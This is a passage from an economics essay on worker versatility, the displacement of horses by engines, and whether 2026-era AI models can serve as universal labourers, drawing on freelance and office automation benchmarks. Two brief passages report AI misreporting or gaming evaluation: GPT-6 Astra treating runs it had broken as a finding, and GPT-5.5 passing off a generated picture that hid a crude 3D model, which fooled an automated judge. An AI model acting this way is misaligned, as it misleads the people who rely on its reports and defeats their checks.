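Shorter training helps too. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took training funded by the US government between 2012 and 2024 with similar workers who only got help looking for a job. Among people leaving occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because trainees moved into less exposed work. The trainees may have been more determined than the people they were matched with, which would make the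 training look more effective than it was.

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, measured the distance between occupations by how much their tasks differ. They found that skills were more portable than economists had thought, but that people who changed occupation mainly moved to jobs with similar tasks, and moved less far as they gained experience. Skill at particular kinds of task accounted for up to 52% of the growth in individuals' wages. This helps to explain the shorter moves, because an experienced worker who moves to a job with very different tasks loses much of the value of those skills.

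*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* tries to estimate which workers could cope with losing their jobs. Its index of adaptive capacity covers 300 occupations and about 92% of the US workforce. Of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI, 23.9 million, or 69%, score above the median. This is only mildly reassuring, because the index ranks workers against each other. If changing jobs became very hard for everyone, about half of all workers would still score above the median.

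The skills people learn in retraining also go out of date, as a grandparent's knowledge does when the climate shifts. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* describes a US programme that began in 1962 and retrained 1.9 million people over the next decade. Men typically trained as machine-shop workers, mechanics or welders, and women typically trained for clerical work. Computers later took over much of the clerical work, so some of those women may have had to retrain again.

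### Why narrow jobs need versatile people

Smith's pin factory shows how much more people can produce by specialising. According to Teaching American History's extract *Of the Division of Labor*, ten workers who split the job into separate operations made 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Working alone and untrained, none of them could have made 20 a day. The difference is at least 240-fold, though the comparison is slightly unfair because it compares practised workers with people who had never learned the trade.

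The division of labour makes individuals narrow, so it seems paradoxical that humans, who are unusually versatile, divide their work far more than any other primate. We might expect specialised jobs to suit a species whose members are born different from one another.

Smith says that a mastiff differs by nature from a greyhound far more than a philosopher does from a porter. But dogs don't trade, so the mastiff gets no benefit from the greyhound's speed. Individuals benefit from each other's differences only if they can share what they produce.

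People also don't need to be born different to gain from specialising. Suppose that fishing and weaving each take 1,000 hours to learn, and that two identical twins want both fish and cloth. If each learns both trades, they spend 4,000 hours learning in total. They could instead learn one trade each, with either twin fishing, and swap fish for cloth. They would then spend 2,000 hours learning, and each would get twice as much practice at their trade.

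Versatility becomes essential when the mix of jobs has to change. A species of born wire-drawers and born pin-pointers could run a pin factory well until someone invented a machine that drew wire. The species would then keep producing wire-drawers it no longer needed until natural selection reduced their number, whereas a human town could stop training children to draw wire.

A workforce can shift between trades quickly without any adult changing jobs. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of workers retire each year. A trade that takes on no new recruits will shrink by a quarter in ten years, while the young people who would have joined it learn something else. If trades decline no faster than that, it is enough for children to be versatile. When a trade collapses in three years, adults have to change trades, and the costs in the Danish study become hard to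 avoid.

The division of labour only needs enough people who could learn each job reasonably well, so people don't have to be born with equal talents. This holds even though Smith probably underestimated how much inherited differences matter, and plenty of children could never become good mathematicians or singers.

### Why versatility pays badly

Versatility is useful, but people usually don't earn a lot for it. The economist David Autor says in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that expertise earns a premium only if it is both necessary for the job and relatively scarce. Versatility may be necessary, but it isn't scarce, because nearly everyone has it.

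Autor compares crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both make quick decisions to prevent fatal collisions, but in 2022 the median US crossing guard earned $33,380 and the median controller $132,250. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) gives slightly later figures of $36,370 and $137,380. Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but a crossing guard would need years of training to direct aircraft.

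Even so, the crossing guard's work isn't simple in any absolute sense. Autor and Thompson point out that generic tasks such as packing boxes or greeting customers need sophisticated human abilities that have been very hard to automate. These tasks pay badly because most adults can do them with almost no training. Wages depend on how rare an ability is among potential workers, so an ability that makes humans remarkable as a species earns a person very little if almost everyone has it.

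Autor and Thompson tested this account on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, so a simple theory of automation would expect both groups to fare about the same. But the accounting clerks mostly lost their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the ones that needed specialised knowledge. The inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Hourly pay here is adjusted for inflation:

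| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by nearly a third. The inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their numbers almost tripled. Growing demand for inventory clerks could explain the extra jobs but would normally push pay up, so more likely the job became open to many more people. The cause is less clear for the accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more and employers needed a limited amount of bookkeeping.

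Thompson told MIT Sloan that something similar happened to taxi drivers. Knowing the streets used to set a good driver apart, but satellite navigation made that knowledge available to everyone, so pay fell and many more people became drivers.

Skills can also be scarce because people restrict access to them. Marx notes that trades were still called "mysteries" in the eighteenth century, and that journeymen in medieval Paris had to swear not to reveal their trade's secrets. The wage premium for expertise may therefore partly reflect restrictions on entry, including some modern licences, as well as the difficulty of learning the work.

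Versatile people do best when a kind of work is new. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise the work requires. Someone who can learn such work quickly can earn that premium for a while, but the premium tends to shrink if enough other people can learn the work too.

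## Why did machines replace horses and not human workers?

Versatility rarely earns a worker much, but it may have protected people from being replaced by machines as horses were. Horses once did most of the heavy work on farms and in city streets, and engines took over nearly all of it in about fifty years. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in 1983. He predicted that human labour would also become less important and eventually disappear from production, but so far this has not happened.

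### Horses before the engine

For centuries, new technology gave horses more to do. A horse can tow about 50 times as much cargo along a canal as it can pull in a cart, so when canals spread through England from about 1750, some people expected transport to need far fewer horses. But canals made transport so much cheaper that people moved far more goods, and demand for horses held steady or grew, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

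Railways replaced horse-drawn coaches, but horses still carried passengers and goods to and from the stations. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the new railway had left only one. Yet the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

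Horses, like human workers, moved into new jobs when machines took their old ones. A forecaster in 1900 could have pointed to a long record of failed predictions about the end of the horse. But the new jobs, like the old ones, were nearly all pulling and carrying, so a machine that did both well could threaten all of them at once.

### The tractor

The internal combustion engine quickly replaced horses in towns. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates that the number of non-farm horses in the United States fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

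Farms changed more slowly because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. They could plough and harrow, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do all three. Rubber tyres, introduced by one manufacturer in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. Even so, 53% of farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, while under 5% had a tractor and no animals.

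The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode also estimate how much pulling power American farms had, in millions of horsepower:

| Year | Animals | Tractors | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

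People who expect AI to replace workers suddenly sometimes describe the replacement of horses as more sudden than it was on farms. Jones, an early employee of the AI company Anthropic, argues in the short 2025 talk *Horses* that engines improved steadily for two centuries but caught up with horses all at once, and that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. On farms, where most of the horses lived, animal power fell by about half in those years and took four decades to fall by 86%. Jones's description fits the towns much better.

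### Why cheap horses didn't keep their jobs

Economists often reassure workers with the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even someone who is worse at everything should still have useful work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests this on a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer with both should therefore have the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

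The horse also has to eat. Suppose the horse adds a dollar a day by hauling at 10 cents a ton-mile, but costs $1.20 a day to feed and stable. The farmer does better without it. Comparative advantage guarantees that the horse can do something useful, but not that the work will cover the cost of keeping it. The economic historian Gregory Clark makes the same point about England's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under 2 million in 1924. In a passage quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, he writes that there was always a wage at which they could all have stayed in work, but "it did not pay for their feed".

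Feed got cheaper as horses disappeared, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the other costs of keeping horses probably fell less. American farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, including on tasks such as grooming that tractors don't require.

In principle, this argument also applies to people, whose labour could be worth less than their food. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives two reasons why this hasn't happened. One is that people, unlike horses, can operate new machines such as tractors, and so produce more.

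Horses lost their jobs because engines eventually became cheaper for almost every task horses did, even if the engine's lead varied from task to task. The history of the tractor doesn't really support the idea that engines were nearly perfect substitutes, beating horses by about the same factor at everything, since for decades tractors were good at ploughing and useless for weeding. Horses had few tasks to begin with, which made it much easier for one kind of machine to cover them all.

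### A hundred workers and two tasks

Farm workers also lost most of their old work. Steckel and White put the number of people working on American farms at 13 million in 1910, when the country had 92 million people, and about 6 million when it had almost 310 million, a fall from 14% of the population to 2%. The tractor was only part of the cause. By 1960 it had replaced nearly all the horses, but Olmstead and Rhode estimate that it was saving the labour of at least 1.72 million workers, or about 13% of the number on farms in 1910.

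Most people whose families had farmed found other work, and the number of jobs in industrial countries kept growing. An example shows how much this depends on people being able to move between tasks. Suppose a product needs equal amounts of two tasks, A and B, and each worker can do one unit of either. With 100 workers split evenly, output is 50. Then a machine makes workers on task A nine times as productive.

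If nobody can change tasks, the 50 workers on A can now do 450 units, but the 50 on B still do 50, so output stays at 50. Task B has become a bottleneck, limiting total output however much of A gets done. Six workers could now do all the work needed on A, so the other 44 add nothing, however hard they work. Employers would have no reason to pay them, much as they had little reason to keep workhorses in 1950.

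If workers can move, 10 stay on A and do 90 units, while 90 work on B and also do 90. With the same machine, output rises to 90, and each worker gets 0.9 units instead of 0.5 if they share it equally. Each worker who moves adds one unit until 40 have moved, so if only 20 can move, output reaches 70.

The example assumes that people want 90 units. If they want only 50, 44 workers have nothing to do, even though they could do either task. Something similar happened in farming, because people can eat only so much. Farm workers needed other products to make, so they depended on people continuing to want new things.

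More efficient technology can also raise demand for whatever it uses. The economist Brad DeLong gives coal as an example in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026). James Watt's steam engine got about four times as much work out of each tonne of coal as earlier engines. That made steam power cheap enough for many new uses, so people burned far more coal. DeLong thinks workers can be like either the coal or the horse, depending on whether a technology makes their labour more useful or replaces it.

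### The race between automation and new tasks

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, built a model in which the list of tasks changes. They order tasks from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. Machines can do the tasks up to some point, and only people can do the rest. Automation moves that point up, while inventors add new tasks at the top and the oldest drop off the bottom.

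Suppose the list runs from task 1 to task 100, and machines do the first 40. If machines take over tasks 41 to 50, people are left with 50 tasks instead of 60. But if ten new tasks also appear at the top of the list and the ten oldest become obsolete, people do tasks 51 to 110 and have 60 again, even though machines still do tasks 41 to 50.

For tasks that machines can do, firms use machines or workers, whichever is cheaper. The model assumes that people's advantage over machines grows as tasks get more complex. Suppose a machine costs $10 per unit of any task and a worker earns $20 an hour. If the worker completes one unit an hour of task 30 and four units an hour of the more complex task 90, labour costs $20 a unit for task 30 and $5 a unit for task 90. A firm would therefore use the machine for task 30 and the worker for task 90.

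These costs also tend to limit automation. If machines take over many tasks at once, wages fall. At $8 an hour, the worker is cheaper for task 30 as well, so firms have less reason to automate and more reason to invent new work for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the economy can then settle into steady growth, with automation and new tasks advancing together. This holds only if machines don't become too cheap. If the machine costs $2 a unit and the wage stays at $20, the machine is cheaper even for task 90, and in the long run machines do everything.

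In *The race between machines and humans* (2016), a plain-language account of the model, the two economists also warn that workers could end up permanently worse off if automation becomes easier to invent than new tasks. Automation can lower wages while raising total output. The economists think firms probably automate too much, because a firm that replaces a well-paid worker saves the whole wage, including any part above what the worker could earn elsewhere. For society, that part is mostly a transfer from the worker to the firm rather than a saving.

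In "The Race between Man and Machine", Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief's comparison of workers to horses by saying that humans have a comparative advantage in new and complex work and "Horses did not." This is plausible, but their model assumes the advantage and doesn't explain it. Railways did create new work for horses, but only in pulling loads. People could also become signalmen or ticket clerks, because they can learn an unfamiliar job from someone's explanation and a few weeks' practice, whereas engineers may need years to design a machine for it. Human adaptability would therefore explain the advantage, at least until machines can learn new jobs as easily.

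### Where the new work came from

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much new work has appeared in the United States. Census staff classify the jobs people report using an index of about 30,000 titles, and they add a title when enough people report a job that doesn't fit the existing ones. The study compared editions of the index to find the titles added in each decade. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. Many additions had little to do with technology, such as "tattooer" in 1950 and "sommelier" in 2010.

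"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that weren't in the Census Bureau's index of occupations in 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The 60% figure is rough because the census doesn't publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation are new, a third of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full records for 1940, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so 60% could be too high. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. People served wine long before 2010, and much new work is old work that has become more specialised or more common. The evidence still supports the idea that displaced labour found other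 uses, though the change looks less dramatic than the 60% figure implies.

The researchers compared the text of American patents with job descriptions to find out what produces new job titles. Inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails, tended to lead to new titles and more employment in that occupation. Inventions that did workers' existing tasks, such as automatic mail sorting, reduced employment and led to no new titles. So automation doesn't necessarily create new work. The job losses associated with automation also seem to have grown since 1980, while the gains from the other kind of invention have not.

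The quality of the new work has changed too. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, new work for graduates has mostly been in the professions, while for people who never went to college it has largely been in low-paid personal and health services. Someone who leaves a factory job to work in a care home is still employed, but may well earn less.

### Parents and children

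Moving to a new kind of work is hardest for people who already have a trade. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble. Years later, they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Retraining can reduce such losses, but it takes time and money that many of these workers don't have.

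The burden of automation can fall on one generation, as it did with telephone operators. Running a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women until dial equipment replaced most operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that women who were already operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work, or out of work, ten years later. Younger women who would once have become operators did about as well as before, because secretarial and service jobs were growing.

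Farm employment fell slowly enough that much of the adjustment could come from farmers' children taking other jobs. Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that it fell from about 13.4 million in 1910 to 7.1 million in 1960, an average of 1.3% a year. About 2.5% of workers retire each year, so farm employment could have fallen that much without any adults leaving before retirement, provided that enough farmers' children worked elsewhere. But many adults left too, especially after 1940, when the decline was faster.

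The number of horses also fell partly because old horses died and were not all replaced. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and presumably bred fewer new ones. Unlike a farmer's daughter, who could become a typist, a young horse had no other occupation to enter.

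Comparing human workers with horses requires care. People control horse breeding, so horse numbers fell as people wanted to own fewer of them. If demand for human labour collapsed, the result would be unemployment or low wages, but the population wouldn't have to shrink.

### Property, votes and customers

Other differences between people and horses might explain why people kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt. A horse gained nothing from the tractor that replaced it, but a person can own shares in the tractor company or vote for a government that taxes it.

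These differences matter a lot for whether people would have an income without work, but they don't explain very well why people still had work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that in every known society, the poorer half has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of the total wealth. Most British men couldn't vote until the 1880s, and women couldn't until 1918, yet employers kept hiring both throughout the Industrial Revolution. Political power probably did more to improve workers' pay and hours than to keep them useful.

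People are also the customers, and as machines made them richer, they spent the money on things people could make or do, such as restaurant meals and medical care. They spent very little on things horses could provide. But endless wants don't guarantee jobs for any particular kind of worker. As Brynjolfsson and McAfee note, demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900 without bringing back the horse. Extra demand helps human workers only if they can do the extra work more cheaply than machines, or if customers specifically want a person to do it.

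Customers sometimes prefer that a human do the work. People pay to watch human athletes, and many would rather talk to a human therapist. Horses have kept similar jobs in racing and pony rides, but far fewer than they had in farming and transport. Demand for human workers of this kind may grow as people get richer. But it can't explain much of why people kept finding work in the past, because few of the farm workers' descendants who went into factories and offices had jobs where the customer cared who did the work.

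DeLong offered another explanation in *What would “peak human” look like?* (2015). Every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed something to control it, and human brains were by far the best at that. Each machine that replaced human muscles therefore also created work for human brains. The tractor fits this explanation well, since it replaced horses but still needed a driver.

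This is compatible with the explanation from adaptability and makes it more specific. People could move from muscle work to control work because the same person can learn to guide a plough, drive a tractor or run a loom. This explanation also suggests that the past is a poor guide once machines can control themselves. DeLong was already worried in 2015 that machines had begun to replace mental as well as physical labour. He noted that the usual reassurance, that displaced workers will always find jobs in another industry, would have sounded just as convincing about horses a century earlier.

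## Can AI and robots now be set to almost any task?

DeLong's explanation of why people kept their jobs is weaker now that AI can do some of the controlling. The latest AI models can operate software, write programs and work on a project for hours or days without help. If they could do this for nearly every kind of work at a modest cost, they would be universal labourers.

A machine could fall short of that by doing too few kinds of work, learning new work too slowly, or lacking a body that can do physical work. AI still falls short in all three ways, but its shortfall in computer work shrank a lot during 2026.

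### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best measure of the range of tasks AI can do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much remote work AI can automate. It contains 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The projects cover 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and were worth over $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, though some very long ones raise the average to 28.9.

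Each project includes a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work a professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. In another, the AI gets only a voiceover recording and has to produce a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's to be at least as good.

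The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives its score as 41.3% and also lists figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

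| Model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best model still fails at most of the projects. But the index compares one model with hundreds of specialists, each working in their own field. An animator who took on all 240 projects would probably fail nearly all the ones that weren't animation, at least without months of study. The model's range is probably already wider than any one person's at short notice.

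The range of tasks that AI can do is also odd by human standards. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that take people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some tasks that skilled professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time video game. Employers therefore can't easily guess which jobs to give them.

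The attempts are fairly cheap. The average project was worth about $600, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Since 15.8% of attempts succeeded, each acceptable project cost at most about $950, which is more than the average freelancer's price. If a model succeeded 41.3% of the time on the same budget, the maximum would be about $360. Neither figure includes paying someone to check which attempts were acceptable, and the projects that AI can do may be cheaper than average.

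Freelance projects also suit AI better than many jobs do, because the client has already written down what they want, while employees often have to work that out for themselves.

### Trying to automate an office

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against requirements they would expect a colleague to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

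Some of the mistakes were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general AI capability. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees either.

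Epoch's test probably makes AI look slightly less useful than it is. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can already do, models could go on failing the test while taking over more and more of the office's work.

A model can meet most of its projects' requirements and still finish very few projects. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 84%, the model meets all ten about 17% of the time, and if the chance rises to 91.5%, this increases to 41%. That is roughly the difference on the Remote Labor Index between Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2. So a modest improvement in quality could have caused the jump, and another could cause a further jump.

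In forecasts Epoch AI published earlier in 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher, expected full automation to take a few years. He had tried to automate his own job in February and found that AI failed every task. He gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029.

### Learning a game and learning a house style

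A universal labourer also has to learn new kinds of work. Humans do this without genetic change, and the closest equivalent for an AI model is learning without further training by its developer. When a model released in November can do something that July's model couldn't, the change is more like very fast evolution than like a worker learning on the job.

Employers may not care how a model learned to do common work, such as bookkeeping. But some jobs exist in only one firm, and developers are unlikely to train a model for those, so the model would have to learn them at work.

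The best-known tests of this kind of learning are the ARC-AGI series, which began with Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. In the third version, the player has to work out the rules and goal of small, unfamiliar games by trial and error, without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the newsletter Latent Space described the test as completely saturated, meaning that scores can hardly improve further.

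MindStudio, an AI software company, notes that OpenAI used an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Older models took the test without it, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Using the adapter seems reasonable, since people playing a game also remember what they were just thinking. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it didn't prove general intelligence.

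At Epoch, models did much worse at learning from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues say that picking up patterns from examples was among the things AI did worst. A game gives the player clear feedback, because a move either works or doesn't, but a newcomer can't see from a folder of good charts which of their features matter.

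It is also unclear how much of what a model learns on the job will last. A person who plays a game all summer is better at it in autumn, but a released model's internal settings usually stay fixed, so it loses what it works out in one session unless it writes it down. When Anthropic let Claude Fable 5 keep notes in files while it played the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved its play three times as much as they had improved Opus 4.8's.

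Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But this compares newer models with older ones, so it mostly shows how quickly developers improve models rather than how quickly a model learns.

Models also need far more experience than people do before they are useful at all. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 50,000 times as much. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this counts heavily against the models.

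Slow learning by AI matters less to an employer, because a developer trains a model once and can then copy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model for a new trade costs $10 million, while training a person costs $30,000. If the trade needs 100 workers, training people is much cheaper, at $3 million in total. If it needs 10,000, the model costs only $1,000 for each worker it replaces. Slow learning is therefore mainly a problem in rare kinds of work, but a labourer who can do almost any task must be able to do many rare ones.

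### Work that a computer can mark

Epoch's models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this difference is general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and how well it does on open-ended ones.

There is good reason to expect such a gap, because models get much more practice at tasks that can be checked automatically. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times, run each program and reinforce whatever produced the ones that worked. But experts have to judge each attempt at making a clear chart or choosing a worthwhile research question, which is slow and expensive.

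Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

Scores on verifiable tasks can also be a poor guide to performance on open-ended ones. *AI #172* describes Agents' Last Exam, a test built from real projects in 55 non-physical occupations and graded objectively, without human judges. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on it. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5. The tests use different projects, which could explain some of the discrepancy, but both are meant to represent real computer work.

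AI has progressed extremely fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer. One example is rewriting the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check every step. AI agents did this in 11 days, according to a September headline in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*, from the newsletter that published Linford (2026). In November, Anthropic reported doing it in 30 hours.

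The Remote Labor Index itself is the best argument against a growing chasm. Its projects are fairly open-ended and people judge the results, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Kapoor and colleagues published their essay the day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the papers that the reviewers rejected came from older agents.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also thinks that AI has become much better at open-ended work. He tried the model before its release and calls it "almost" AGI, defined narrowly as matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. When he asked for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers, its first attempt was a video with a twist ending, in which he saw creativity and judgement. The request was unusually favourable, though, because it let the model choose what to make. The client who wanted a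 ring with a different stone needed that specific change.

Good evidence suggests that AI does better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, but it is harder to say whether the gap is growing. A model that already scores 99.9% on a test has little room to improve its score, which could make the gap look smaller than it is. A pass-or-fail measure such as the Remote Labor Index can also rise suddenly after a small improvement in quality. But Fable 5.2's score makes it hard to argue that AI is stuck on open-ended work.

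### Who checks the work?

A worker who succeeds at 41% of tasks is much more useful if the employer knows in advance which tasks those are. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan points out that an accuracy of 70% could describe two very different agents. One does the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a firm can give it only those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between the two.

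The team measured reliability separately by checking whether agents gave consistent results, handled small changes, detected their own failures and avoided disastrous mistakes. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. These results predate Fable 5.2, so the newest models may be more reliable.

Somebody has to check AI's work until it becomes more reliable. Suppose a project takes a professional 12 hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and the professional starts again from scratch whenever the attempt fails. With a success rate of 2.5%, the professional spends an average of 12.7 hours per project, which is longer than without AI. The average falls to 11.1 hours at a success rate of 15.8%, and to 8 hours at 41.3%. Even when AI saves four hours per project, the firm still needs someone who knows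 the trade to redo the failed attempts.

Using AI to check the work doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture of the room that came from an image generator. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is the kind of task AI agents were worst at.

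Narayanan concludes that an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes have very serious consequences. A universal labourer would need all three, at least for much medical, legal and engineering work. Many human workers don't have all three either. Hospitals supervise junior doctors for years, for example, although a junior doctor can usually tell when to ask for help.

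### Robots

None of these tests involves physical work, which is most of what farmers, builders, nurses and cleaners do. Mollick excludes physical work from his definition of AGI, and adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

AI models made for computer work are improving at controlling robots, at least in simulation. On a test called RoboDojo Sim, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Linford reports that independent evaluators have also connected GPT-6 Astra to a real robot arm. So the same general model may eventually be able to both write programs and fold laundry.

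A score earned in simulation is weak evidence that a robot could tidy a stranger's kitchen. A simulation contains only the objects and materials its makers put in, while a real kitchen might have a sticking drawer, a wet glass and a cat. A robot that drops a real glass also has to deal with the pieces instead of restarting the simulation. A convincing test would put robots in homes they had never seen, give them chores they hadn't practised, and count how often a person had to step in.

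However good the AI is, somebody also has to build every extra robot, whereas a firm with enough computers can run another copy of a model within minutes. The price of a robot matters much less if it can do many jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot costs $50,000 and lasts five years. If it can only pick fruit, and works 200 hours a year, it costs $50 per hour of work. If it can also pack boxes, clean offices and stack shelves, and so works 4,000 hours a year, it costs $2.50 per hour. A general-purpose robot could therefore take over seasonal and occasional jobs that would never justify a specialised machine.

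## What happens to wages and growth when machines are universal labourers?

Most workers who lost their jobs to machines eventually found others, because people could learn new kinds of work before machines could do them. The economist Anton Korinek argues in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it did so in the past because the economy was short of human labour. If machines could do almost any task, they could take the new jobs as well as the old ones.

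### How long new work lasts

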